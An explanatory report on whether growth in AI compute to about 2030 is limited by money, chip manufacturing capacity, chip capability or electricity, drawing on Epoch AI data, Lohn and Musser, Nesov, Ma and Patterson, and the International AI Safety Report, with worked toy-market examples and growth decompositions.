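# Is AI compute limited by the cost and manufacture of chips or by what the chips can do?

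## What it means for hardware to limit AI compute

AI compute is the total computing power of the chips that companies use to train and run AI systems. Most of it comes from specialised processors, such as Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units) and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units), which carry out many simple arithmetic operations at once. The total can grow if chips get cheaper, factories make more of them, or each chip does more useful work. People who follow the industry disagree about whether cost, manufacturing or the work each chip can do limits growth from 2026 to about 2030.

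Leaders at most major AI companies have publicly said that they want to buy more chips than they can get, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research institute Epoch AI. Chips and computing time also make up 54% to 62% of spending at the leading AI companies whose accounts allow a breakdown. Both facts are often grouped under "the cost and manufacture of hardware", but they involve two problems with different solutions. A company that can't afford enough chips needs cheaper chips or more money from investors. If companies have the money but there aren't enough chips to buy, someone needs to build another factory. Until then, giving every buyer more money will mostly raise prices.

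### How an AI chip is made

Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most of the world's AI chips. Broadcom does some of the design work for Google, and Marvell and Alchip do some for Amazon. Most designers leave manufacturing to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes nearly all of the world's supply.

TSMC prints circuits onto a wafer, a silicon disc 12 inches across. Each wafer yields a few dozen usable logic dies, the pieces that do the arithmetic. The industry calls each generation of chip-making technology a process node and names it 5 nm, 3 nm, 2 nm and so on, with smaller numbers for newer generations. At these nodes, TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print features smaller than a virus. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes them.

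A logic die needs data to reach it quickly, so manufacturers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it. Three companies make HBM: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A chip's memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second it can read from this memory.

Advanced packaging is the manufacturing step that joins the die and memory. TSMC's version is called CoWoS, for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. The die and the memory stacks sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). When a finished package fails its test, the die and memory inside it are lost too. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its component data assumes that packaging starts about eight weeks before the finished chip is sold, so a shortage at this step can take about two months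 to show up in sales.

Every leading AI chip needs all three inputs, as Epoch AI stresses, so stockpiling logic dies adds no compute if there is no memory to go with them.

Nvidia does not publish what its chips cost to make. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates that the B200, one of Nvidia's recent chips, contains $2,900 of memory and $900 of logic dies, with packaging adding $1,100 and losses from failed packages about $1,000. Buyers reportedly pay $30,000 to $40,000, so the gap between production cost and price implies a margin for Nvidia of roughly 80% of the price. The true margin is probably lower, because the estimate leaves out research and software, and Nvidia sells most of these chips inside larger systems that likely earn it a lower margin.

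The chips then go into servers, and the servers go into racks. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* uses as its standard example an Nvidia rack a little over two metres tall, which holds 72 chips and uses over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Air cannot carry off that much heat, so operators pump liquid through metal plates mounted on the chips. The site also needs a grid connection or its own power plant, and often both. A large site takes around two years to build, though xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reportedly built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

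All of this is capital expenditure, meaning spending on long-lived assets such as data centres, chips and factories. The $32 billion that OpenAI's data centre at Abilene, Texas, will need covers construction as well as computing equipment.

### Two ways to count the same compute

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is the basic unit of computing work. It is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip can do each second. Because chips differ, analysts often convert them to H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. A Google TPU v7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of chips shipped, counts a million TPU v7s as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

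That conversion rests on a simple identity:

*compute added in a year = chips sold × performance per chip*

In a recent quarter, the compute in new TPU shipments grew both because there were more chips and because the mix shifted towards more powerful ones. Broadcom's shipments of TPUs rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, and the compute in those shipments doubled, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a running collection of its data. The increase in the number of chips accounts for a factor of 1.65, and the shift towards more powerful chips accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.2.

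The same total can also be reached through money:

*compute added in a year = spending on chips × performance per dollar*

Performance per dollar, or price-performance, is the peak computing performance that a dollar of chip price buys. Epoch AI calculates it for each quarter by dividing the total performance of all the chips sold by the total spent on them. The two identities always give the same result, because spending is the number of chips times their average price, and performance per dollar is the average performance per chip divided by that price, so the price cancels. Since both are true by definition, they hold whether factories or money is the limit, and neither can be used to tell which it is.

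It is also easy to count one improvement twice, once as falling costs and once as better chips. In constant dollars, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times what the company's P100 cost at its launch in 2016, and it delivers roughly 200 times the performance. A dollar spent on the GB300 therefore buys about 37 times as much computation. That can be described as a fall in the cost of computation, but it came entirely from the chip's higher performance, since the chip itself became more expensive.

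Performance per dollar can also rise without technical progress if the seller accepts a smaller margin. Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300 in the same data. But Epoch AI prices Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and Nvidia's at what outside customers pay, so some of that advantage, perhaps much of it, is Nvidia's profit.

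"Performance" needs care as well. Chip capability, what one chip can do on AI work, covers operations per second but also memory bandwidth, links to other chips and work per watt. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models how long a rack of 72 chips takes to serve Kimi K2.6, an open model with about a trillion parameters (the learned numbers that make up the model). The time for each stage is whichever is longer, the time to do the arithmetic or the time to move the data:

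*time = max(computing time, data-moving time)*

When the rack processes a user's request, arithmetic takes longer than fetching data from memory. To generate the answer, however, the rack must fetch about 500 gigabytes of parameters from memory for every token (a word or piece of a word). At 576 terabytes per second, each fetch takes nearly a millisecond, however fast the logic dies are. Operators reduce but don't eliminate the problem by serving hundreds of users from each fetch.

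So a chip can have much better specifications than its predecessor but be only a little better at a given job. A rack of GB300s does 50% more low-precision operations per second than a rack of GB200s, Nvidia's preceding product, but has the same memory bandwidth. Capacity for a given job can also grow faster than the number of operations. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents (systems that work through long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6 times in a year in which compute, counted in operations, grew 2.6 times.

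### A market with one hundred dollars

A small invented market separates the possible limits. Buyers have $100 between them. A chip costs $10 and does 1 unit of work.

Suppose first that factories can make only 8 chips. Buyers take all 8, get 8 units of compute and have $20 left over. If the price halves to $5, they still get 8 chips, because there are no others. If factories instead raise output by 25%, buyers get 10 chips and 10 units of compute.

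If factories can instead make 20 chips but buyers can afford only 10, buyers get 10 units of compute and half the capacity stands idle. Halving the price would double compute to 20 units. At the original price, more factory capacity would add no compute, because buyers already can't afford all the chips the factories can make.

If a chip does 2 units instead of 1 at the same price, and takes the same materials and factory time to make, compute rises from 8 to 16 in the market short of chips and from 10 to 20 in the market short of money. Better chips therefore look like the safest answer to any shortage, but that answer can fail if they take more materials or factory time to make.

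The 8-chip limit could come from memory if the world has only 8 stacks of HBM and each chip uses one. If a new chip does 2 units of work but needs two stacks, factories can make only 4 chips, which together do the same 8 units of work as before. Newer real chips also need more memory. The B200 has 192 gigabytes of HBM, compared with the H100's 80, and it uses two large logic dies. Work per dollar matters to a buyer with a fixed budget, but work per gigabyte matters to an industry short of memory. This is also why counts of finished chips cannot show which part of the supply chain is limiting production, as Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* points out.

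The $20 left over in the market with 8 chips is unrealistic, because buyers with unspent money will bid against each other. The price can rise to $12.50, at which 8 chips absorb the full $100. The number of chips still limits compute and is the reason the price is high, though an observer who sees buyers spend everything they have on expensive chips may conclude that the price is the limit. If the manufacturer halved its production cost but still made 8 chips, the saving would go into the seller's margin and compute would stay at 8 chips.

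AI chips seem to sell for far more than their parts cost. Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip components puts the cost of parts for the four largest US designers' chips at about $53 billion for 2025, while the institute's quarterly estimates of what buyers spent on AI chips total roughly $196 billion for a slightly wider set of designers. But a wide margin alone is weak evidence of a shortage, because a seller with few rivals can charge far above cost even with plenty of stock.

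Even when money is the limit, halving the price of chips less than doubles the compute a budget can buy, because chips also need servers, buildings and cooling. If these add $5 for every $10 chip, halving the chip's price cuts the total cost per chip from $15 to $10, so the same budget buys 50% more compute.

### Two tests for a binding constraint

An input is a binding constraint if adding more of it, with the other inputs unchanged, would raise total AI compute. Suppose the budget covers 10 chips at $10 each, and each chip provides 1 unit of compute. If factories can make only 8 chips, one more chip adds 1 unit of compute and another $10 adds nothing. If they can make 20, another $10 adds 1 unit and one more chip adds nothing. The binding constraint can change as an input grows. Once factory output rises from 8 to 10, the budget is spent, so an eleventh chip adds nothing.

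Whether an input limits AI compute also depends on how fast its supply can grow. An input may be fully used today without being a lasting limit, if buyers can get more of it within a few months. Advanced logic wafers were in roughly this position in 2024 and 2025. The factories were busy, but the four largest US designers of AI chips used only about 11% of the output, and much of the rest went into phones, PCs and networking equipment. AI companies could get more by outbidding those customers. HBM and CoWoS packaging already went almost entirely to AI, so AI companies had hardly any other customers to outbid, and increasing the supply required new production lines. Epoch AI therefore calls logic the "softer" constraint of that period.

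In the invented market, the same difference determines what the unspent $20 can buy. If phone makers hold the factory time needed for the 2 missing chips, the money can buy that time from them and end the shortage. If the factory for those chips does not exist yet, the money can only help pay to build it, and the compute arrives once construction is finished.

A common shortcut merges the two tests into one. A teaching calculator from a Stanford course assumes that compute grows only as fast as its slowest-growing input, whether that is chips, memory bandwidth, energy or networks. Its makers call it a toy and acknowledge that the inputs depend on one another and that several can partly limit compute at the same time. The calculator also compares growth rates, whereas the present limit depends on amounts. If there were power for twice as many new chips as factories can make this year, and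 chip output grew by 50% a year while power supply grew by 20%, power would be the slowest-growing input from the start but would not limit compute for a little over three years. A forecast to 2030 therefore needs to include both how much slack there is now and how fast it is disappearing.

### Adding a limit on electricity

Chips that no one can power add nothing to the compute in use, though they still count as sold. In a third case of the invented market, each chip draws 1 kilowatt, factories can make up to 20 chips, buyers still have $100, and the sites have power for only 6 chips. The third column of figures below shows the result beside the two earlier cases, in which electricity is plentiful.

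| Change | Factories make 8 | Factories make 20 | Factories make 20, power for 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| Price of a chip halves | 8 | 20 | 6 |
| Factory output rises 25% | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| One more kilowatt of power | 8 | 10 | 7 |
| Chip does twice the work, same power | 16 | 20 | 12 |
| Chip does twice the work, twice the power | 16 | 20 | 6 |
| Chip does the same work, half the power | 8 | 10 | 10 |

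When power is the limit, a better chip adds compute only if it does more work per watt. If a chip is twice as fast but draws twice the electricity, buyers need 3 chips instead of 6 and save $30, but the total stays at 6 units. A chip that is no faster but draws half the power raises the total to 10 units, at which point the money runs out.

The whole example fits in one line. Compute is the smallest of three products:

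*money × performance per dollar*
*factory output × performance per chip*
*electricity × performance per watt*

Performance is the numerator in all three ratios, which is the main strength of the case for better chips. The denominators differ, so a design that does well against one limit may do nothing to ease another.

Designers have improved work per watt as well as speed. A leading chip now draws around 1,000 watts, but by Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as its A100 from 2020. Epoch AI also estimates that a data centre typically uses about twice the rated power of its chips, because servers, networks and cooling draw power too. In the invented market, a site with a 12-kilowatt connection could therefore run 6 one-kilowatt chips. If the operator cut the overhead from one kilowatt per chip to half a kilowatt, the site could run 8, without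 a new power plant or better chips.

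## The main answers and the case for each

People who have studied the question give five main answers. Four are that AI compute is limited by factory output, by money, by what each chip can do, or by electricity. The fifth is that none of these will stop growth before 2030. People disagree partly because they measure different things. Some count all the AI chips in the world, and others estimate how much computing a single company can put into a training run, the months of computation that produce one model. A shortage could hold down the world total for years while the largest training runs kept growing, because a few rich companies can take a bigger share of the chips.

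### Too few chips

Epoch AI concluded that packaging and memory were the main bottleneck in the AI chip supply chain in 2025. That year, the four largest US designers of AI chips took more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only a small part of its advanced logic dies.

Factories make the logic die about 16 weeks before a chip ships, so for this estimate Epoch AI compares chips shipped in 2025 with wafers from roughly September 2024 to August 2025. TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch takes outside estimates for the end of each year and interpolates the months between. Epoch also estimates the number of chips, by dividing the revenue that companies report for whole divisions by a likely average price.

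The evidence of a shortage is better for packaging than for memory. For packaging, Epoch AI divides what the four companies used by what the production lines could handle, so a share above 90% means the lines were close to full. For memory, it divides by Micron's estimate of the market's size in dollars. Hardly anyone else buys HBM, so AI companies would have a very high share of that market in a glut as well as in a shortage. The case for a memory shortage therefore needs other evidence, such as rising prices or suppliers turning customers away.

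The argument also assumes that buyers want more chips at the current price than they can get, and that suppliers need a long time to add production lines. If both are true, new packaging and memory lines should raise AI chip output within months, and buyers should take the extra chips without a large price cut. Idle packaging lines or large stocks of unsold chips would be strong evidence against the argument.

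### Too little money

Compute for the largest models has grown much faster than chips have improved, and bigger budgets have made up the difference. Several forecasters infer that compute growth must slow once budgets stop rising.

Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, worked out how soon that would happen. They started from a 2018 finding by OpenAI researchers that the compute used to train the largest models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing about 11.5-fold each year.

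A petaFLOPS-day is the work a computer does in a day at a thousand trillion operations per second. At Google's rental prices, one cost about $450. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took around 3,600 petaFLOPS-days, or $1.65 million. Under the trend, a model would use just over a million petaFLOPS-days by the end of 2021 and cost more than $450 million. A single model would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023. By October 2024 it would cost as much as a year of the Apollo programme, scaled to today's economy (about $450 billion), and by June 2026 as much as the whole US economy produces in a year.

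Cheaper computing barely delays these dates. Lohn and Musser found that if the compute a dollar buys doubled every two years, the cost would reach US GDP in May 2027, only 11 months later. Compute grows 11.5-fold a year and compute per dollar about 1.4-fold, so budgets still have to grow about eightfold every year.

Money was only one of the three limits in the report. Even a buyer with unlimited funds would run out of chips. Lohn and Musser estimated that 35 million AI processors reached data centres each year, though they thought this figure was too high. If the trend continued, by the end of 2025 a single model would require every processor in every data centre for three years. An error of a factor of ten in the count would shift that date by only one year. The third limit was coordination between processors. The largest models no longer fit on one processor, so the processors have to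 pass results to one another, and at a large enough scale this traffic becomes congested. Lohn and Musser called managing it "arguably the main impediment" to larger models.

The trend broke at about the time predicted. Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that training GPT-4 in 2022 took around 2×10²⁵ operations, or about 230,000 petaFLOPS-days. That is less than a quarter of what the trend projected for the end of 2021. By the end of 2024, the projection was roughly 400 times the training compute of the largest models Nesov lists.

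Lohn and Musser's broader forecast was less accurate. They expected AI to advance mainly through more efficient algorithms and hardware, with much smaller increases in compute. But compute for the largest models kept growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. By then, a leading training run cost around $500 million, and the next generation was on course to cost $1 billion to $10 billion. Meta had announced plans to spend $65 billion on computing infrastructure, and OpenAI $500 billion. Coordinating large numbers of GPUs also proved manageable. The largest system in Lohn and Musser's 2022 report had 4,480 GPUs, while the leading models of 2024 were trained on about 100,000, by Nesov's count.

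The arithmetic in *AI and Compute* was sound, and it correctly ruled out continued doubling every 3.4 months. It couldn't show how fast compute would grow afterwards, because that depended on how much investors would spend. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* made a similar argument from a slower trend, a doubling every six months. It predicted that once budgets grew only as fast as the economy, compute would double more slowly than it had before the current wave of AI, when doubling usually took 20 months.

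Nesov applies the argument to the end of this decade. The computing power of the systems that train leading models has grown about 3.55 times a year. Better price-performance accounts for about 1.4 times a year, and extra spending accounts for the rest. If that continued, the 2030 system would cost $770 billion. Nesov doubts that any company could pay for it unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Without more money, growth would fall to about 1.4 times a year.

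The argument depends mostly on that condition. If AI remains mildly useful to nearly everyone, Nesov suggests, it might earn on the order of $100 billion a year, as today's technology giants do. If it can do a good part of human work, its potential revenue is comparable to the world's wages, which run to tens of trillions of dollars a year. The money doesn't have to be private, either. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) notes in its projection that spending beyond the limits of private companies could push growth higher.

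Readers of the essay objected that if demand stalled, Nvidia would have to accept a smaller margin, and the same budget would buy more compute. Nesov replied that this could happen only once and would cut the cost of a training system by at most about 60%, equal to 2.8 years of ordinary improvement. Another reader pointed out that chip companies pay for research out of their sales, so if spending on chips stops growing, chips may also improve more slowly, which would make the slowdown worse.

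Lohn and Musser, like Nesov, write about the largest training system that one company can afford. World compute could keep growing after companies reach that limit if more of them bought chips to run models for their customers. Nesov accepts this and considers chip supply more relevant to that worldwide growth than to any one company's budget.

The money view's forecast would be wrong if companies kept multiplying their spending after 2028 without revenue to match. The view would also be wrong about the present if buyers already had money for chips but could not get them.

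### Chips that do too little

*The Transistor Cliff*, an essay by Sarah Constantin in *Asterisk* magazine, written when GPT-4 was the newest large model, explains why chips might stop improving. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors (tiny electrical switches) on a chip doubles about every two years, and it has held by that count. But Gordon Moore wrote about the number of transistors at the lowest price per transistor, and by the essay's figures that price stopped falling in 2011 and has since risen.

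If so, most of the later gains in compute per dollar must have come from getting more operations out of each transistor. Lohn and Musser describe one way to do this, which is to calculate with less precise numbers. Nvidia's A100 of 2020 offered only 5% more standard-precision operations per dollar than its V100 of 2017, but at lower precision the newer chips could train models two to three times faster. Designers can't keep lowering precision indefinitely, because a model gets worse when its numbers are too imprecise.

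The *Asterisk* essay describes two physical limits on smaller transistors. The first is on the gate, which turns the transistor's current on and off. A smaller gate takes less energy to switch, and once that energy is as small as the energy of random thermal motion, heat alone switches the transistor on and off. A 2015 estimate puts the minimum gate length at 4 to 5 nanometres, which the essay forecast the industry would reach by 2030. (Names of process nodes such as "3 nm" do not refer to gate length.) The second limit is on printing circuits with light, which cannot resolve details much smaller than its wavelength. Paolo Gargini, chair of the industry's technology roadmap, expected this method to reach its limit around 2029.

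The essay concludes that if chips improve more slowly, the largest models could keep growing at the same rate only if companies used many more chips and spent far more. Slow progress in chips therefore puts more strain on factories and budgets. The essay also considers a much tighter limit, in which memory bandwidth is the constraint and training compute could only triple by 2030. By comparison, Nesov estimates that training compute rose about fifteenfold between GPT-4 and the largest models of 2024.

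There are good reasons to doubt that transistor density is near its limit. It has doubled about every two and a half years for half a century, despite several problems that engineers expected to stop it. The industry's roadmap projected that transistors would keep shrinking until about 2028, reaching around 20 times the density of Nvidia's 2020 chips. After that, manufacturers can stack transistors in layers. Flash memory, the kind in phones and memory cards, already has more than a hundred layers, and the *Asterisk* essay itself expects stacking and better packaging to raise density at least tenfold by 2030. A reader of Nesov's essay thinks that progress in density has slowed by a factor of two at most.

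But fitting more transistors on a chip doesn't guarantee more useful work. Stacked layers have less surface through which to lose heat, and a chip with twice the transistors and no gain in efficiency can't run them all at full speed on the same power. The physical argument also doesn't cover price, so it addresses the claim that transistors can't shrink but not the claim that they no longer get cheaper.

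A separate complaint is that today's chips are poorly suited to generating text. Ma and Patterson (2026), both at Google, make this case in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*. They write that no one has yet designed a GPU or TPU solely for language model inference, which is running finished models for users. Text generation depends mostly on memory bandwidth, which grew only 17-fold on Nvidia's chips from 2012 to 2022, while the number of high-precision operations they could do each second grew 80-fold.

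Newer models put more strain on memory. Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Mixture-of-experts models use only a few of their many specialised parts for each word, but the system has to store all of them. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) has also become more expensive. A gigabyte of HBM cost about 35% more in 2025 than in 2023, Ma and Patterson report, while the price of ordinary computer memory fell by nearly half between 2022 and 2025. All memory prices then jumped in 2026. The chip companies Cerebras and Groq tried to do without HBM by filling their chips with SRAM, a fast memory built into the die. Language models soon became too large for it, and both companies had to add external memory.

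The other half of the complaint is the delay between chips. A model too large for one chip runs on many, which constantly send each other small messages. Performance then depends more on how soon each message arrives than on how much data the link can carry. Adding chips can increase the delay, since messages may have to pass through more points on the way.

Among other remedies, Ma and Patterson propose stacking flash memory in the same way as HBM, which would give ten times the capacity. Flash wears out with frequent rewriting, so it would hold only data that rarely changes, such as a finished model's parameters. Their figures are rough comparisons of components, and they present the proposals as directions for research.

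Ma and Patterson give strong evidence that chips and models are poorly matched, but weaker evidence that chip capability is the main limit, because a better match would help whatever the main limit is. They describe the problem as partly one of cost, since companies find the best models expensive to serve, and they acknowledge that software can ease the memory problem. The claim that capability is the main limit would look wrong if companies could keep generating more text, at a steady cost and speed, by buying more of the same chips.

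### Too little electricity

Ma and Patterson give a mild version of the electricity argument. A chip's performance has to fit within the capacity of a data centre, and power often limits that capacity. The stronger version adds that companies can get chips sooner than new power connections, so at some point chips will sit unused until power is available.

The price of electricity matters little here. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $50 billion, of which $34 billion is computing equipment, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis cited in the discussion of Nesov's essay. A company with that much equipment standing idle would pay a very high price for power, but it may be unable to buy an earlier connection.

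The argument is weaker because companies can build their own power plants beside data centres and can reuse old sites. Chips go out of date within a few years, while buildings, cooling and power supply last much longer. Nesov expects companies eventually to put new chips into old sites, so that each new generation would need extra power only to the extent that total demand grows. If electricity is the limit, finished chips should be sitting in storage because there is nowhere to plug them in. Data centres that have power but no chips would suggest a chip shortage instead.

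### No hard stop before 2030

Bengio and colleagues judge that the compute used to train each leading model could keep growing at its present rate until about 2030 without "fundamental bottlenecks in chip manufacturing or energy production". If it grows fivefold each year, the largest training runs of 2030 will use roughly 3,000 times as much compute as those of early 2026. The report bases this judgement on earlier analyses of production, investment and technology, not on a new calculation, and it does not rank the limits on compute.

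In the same chapter, Bengio and colleagues warn that the returns on these investments are uncertain. Consumers' trust in AI is low on average, and many firms struggle to put it to use. If hundreds of billions of dollars earn too little, companies may cut their spending sharply, which would substantially slow growth in compute. The chapter also lists several gaps in the evidence, including whether energy production, chip manufacturing and capital expenditure can keep pace.

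Their report includes four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and treats all four as plausible. In one, progress stalls, possibly because developers can't get enough compute or because investment collapses. In another, progress slows, partly because of bottlenecks in hardware and energy. In the third, progress continues at its recent pace and compute meets no substantial limit before 2030. In the fourth, AI increasingly speeds up its own development. The report therefore doesn't simply forecast that compute will grow 3,000-fold.

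This answer is also compatible with a shortage today. Memory suppliers could limit the number of chips sold in 2026 while a few leading developers still got enough for larger training runs. To refute the answer, someone would have to show a shortage that money and several years of construction could not clear by 2030. A fall in investment would slow growth but would not refute the answer, which concerns only what is technically feasible.

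### Where the views part

One reader of Nesov's essay answered it with a different sum. Nesov multiplies the money invested by the compute that a dollar buys. The reader multiplied four other quantities:

*training compute = computing power per area of chip × area of chips produced × share used for one training run × length of the run*

This version separates chip technology from chip production, which price-performance combines. It allows for slow improvement in transistors while factories expand quickly, or the reverse. The two writers began with different estimates of the coming slowdown, but after both made adjustments, they arrived at nearly the same long-run rate. The choice of calculation therefore matters less than its inputs, which depend on a few questions of fact.

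One argument that cost and manufacture are the limit comes from past growth in AI compute, which Nesov attributes more to spending than to improvements in price-performance. If that is right, slower progress in transistors threatens growth less than a fall in investment or a delay at chip factories would.

Epoch AI and Nesov disagree less than they might seem to about whether buyers lack money or chips, because one describes 2025 and the other describes the years after 2028. A shortage of chips could turn into a shortage of money if factories catch up with demand around the time investors lose patience.

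How soon factories could catch up depends on which part of the supply chain is at capacity. The same reader of Nesov's essay points out that once AI companies have taken all the advanced wafers they can from other customers, chip output can grow only as fast as companies build new factories.

The views also differ on how well adding chips can substitute for improving them. For training, the jump from 4,480 GPUs to about 100,000 suggests that adding chips can substitute to a large extent. For generating text, Ma and Patterson's point about delays between chips suggests that larger systems can slow responses, which matters especially when a user is waiting.

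Whether power runs out before chips or money depends on timing, which people have predicted poorly. Nesov wrote in 2025 that there was too little talk of five-gigawatt sites to be sure companies would build them by 2028, and thought two-gigawatt sites more likely. But Nesov added that in 2023 there had been no clear sign of the one-gigawatt sites of 2026 either.

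## What has driven the growth of AI compute so far

Three good records of past growth in AI compute cover the largest training runs, the largest AI supercomputers and all the AI chips sold. Over the full period of each record, more hardware contributed at least as much to growth as better hardware. How much more it contributed depends on whether one measures the hardware in chips, dollars or watts.

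### The largest training runs

The compute that goes into training a model is a product of four things:

*training compute = number of chips × performance per chip × training time × utilisation*

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. Epoch AI fitted a steady growth rate to each of the first three factors, using models since 2018 that ranked in the top ten for training compute. To measure the uncertainty, it repeated the calculation on 500 random redraws of the models. Each year, the number of chips grew by a factor of 1.69 (the middle 80% of results ran from 1.50 to 1.91), training time by 1.53 (1.37 to 1.71) and performance per chip by 1.41 (1.36 to 1.48).

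As percentages, these are increases of 69%, 53% and 41%. Together they raise compute by about 265% a year, rather than their sum of 163%, because the three factors multiply. Their logarithms add, so each factor's share of the growth is its logarithm divided by the sum of the three logarithms.

| Factor | Growth a year | Natural logarithm | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 0.525 | 41% |
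| Training time | 1.53× | 0.425 | 33% |
| Performance per chip | 1.41× | 0.344 | 27% |
| All three | 3.65× | 1.294 | 100% (101% after rounding) |

Epoch AI estimated that training compute grew by a factor of 4.17 a year when it fitted compute directly, but multiplying the separate growth rates of the three factors gives 3.65. The estimates differ because of missing data, as developers disclose the number of chips for some models and the training time for others. For models with all three figures, the product grew by a factor of 4.27 a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from 4.17.

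The shares are fairly stable when the choice of models or the start year changes. Among the top five models instead of the top ten, the number of chips accounts for about 48% of growth. Starting in 2017 instead of 2018 raises the estimated growth in performance per chip to 1.6 times a year. Epoch AI left out utilisation because it had estimates for only 22 models, but these suggest a small rise that would account for about 7% of growth.

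A third of the growth came from training models for longer, which doesn't add to the world's stock of AI compute. Of the growth that came from hardware, 60% came from using more chips and 40% from higher performance per chip.

Training runs can't keep getting longer at this rate. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that if runs lengthened by a factor of 1.4 each year, the largest in 2030 could last 16 months, longer than earlier research found optimal. If training time stopped growing, developers who wanted 4.2 times as much compute each year would need hardware to grow by a factor of 4.2 a year, instead of the 2.4 implied by Epoch AI's figures.

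More recent cost data show a similar pattern. The November 2026 edition of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that training compute for leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, and that training costs have grown by a factor of 3.5 a year. If the two figures cover comparable models, higher spending accounts for about 78% of the growth in compute. That share includes the effect of longer training runs, which cost more.

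### The largest supercomputers

Pilz and colleagues collected public data on about 500 AI supercomputers that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. They counted a system only if it stood on one campus and had at least 1% of the performance of the leading system of its time. They calculated growth rates from the 57 systems that were among the world's ten fastest when they started up.

The performance of these systems, measured in 16-bit operations, grew by a factor of 2.5 a year (90% interval 2.4 to 2.7). The number of chips grew by a factor of 1.6 a year (1.5 to 1.8), and so did performance per chip (1.5 to 1.7), so each accounts for half of the growth. Performance per chip grew faster in these systems than the 1.38 times a year that Pilz and colleagues cite for AI chips generally. They think this is because the biggest systems use the best chips available.

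The same growth splits differently when measured by cost. Hardware costs grew by a factor of 1.9 a year after inflation, which accounts for about 70% of the growth in performance. Higher performance per dollar accounts for the other 30%. This is consistent with the earlier split because each chip, with its share of the servers and network, became about 20% more expensive every year. Power demand doubled every year, so extra electricity accounts for about three quarters of the growth and higher performance per watt for the rest.

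The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and many of its costs are estimates that could be wrong by a factor of three. The measured growth rate also depends on the starting point. Summit, an American government machine with 27,648 chips, led the field in January 2019. By March 2025, xAI's Colossus had 200,000 chips and 57 times Summit's performance. That is growth of only 1.9 times a year, well below the fitted rate of 2.5, because Summit was unusually large for its time. Even so, the number of chips rose about 7 times and performance per chip about 8 times, so the two still contributed about equally to the growth.

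The largest AI computing sites have since grown faster. According to Epoch AI, the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a growth rate of about 3.3x a year. The trend in Pilz and colleagues' data pointed to a leading system equal to 500,000 H100s in June 2026 and one million in June 2027. Meta's Prometheus site had already reached the equivalent of about 760,000 in May 2026, and by November Epoch AI put Colossus 2, the successor to Colossus, at 1.5 million.

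The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, while the record for compute has doubled every seven. By these figures, extra power accounts for about 70% of the growth in compute, close to its share in the earlier period. Both records cover only about two years and a handful of sites.

OpenAI has disclosed its total power capacity, which allows a rough check for one company. Its capacity rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold over the same period, so roughly 80% of the growth came from using more power. The check isn't independent, though, because Epoch AI based its compute estimate on the power figures.

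### All the AI chips sold

The broadest record covers sales of 24 types of AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly spending on them rose 16-fold, from $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60.1 billion in the last quarter of 2025, in 2025 dollars. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold, so the compute sold per quarter grew about 40-fold. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for 75% of that growth and performance per dollar for 25%.

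These figures use only the first and last quarters. On that basis, price-performance grew 40% a year and spending grew by a factor of 2.7 a year. When Epoch AI fitted a trend to all twelve quarters, it found that price-performance grew 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%). The same kind of fit to the spending figures gives growth by a factor of 2.4 a year. On the fitted rates, spending accounts for 69% of the growth in compute, or between 64% and 74% across the interval for price-performance.

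The two methods give different results mainly because the first quarter of 2023 was unusual. Spending was still very low, and nearly a third of it went to a group of chips that includes Google's TPUs, which Epoch AI prices at roughly what Google pays. This made the quarter's average price-performance higher than in any of the next three. A fitted trend depends less on any single quarter, but it assumes steady growth, and price-performance didn't grow steadily.

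| Period | Spending per quarter | Performance per dollar | Compute sold per quarter | Share of growth from spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 to Q2 2024 | 7.1× | 1.06× | 7.6× | 97% |
| Q2 2024 to Q4 2025 | 2.2× | 2.4× | 5.3× | 48% |

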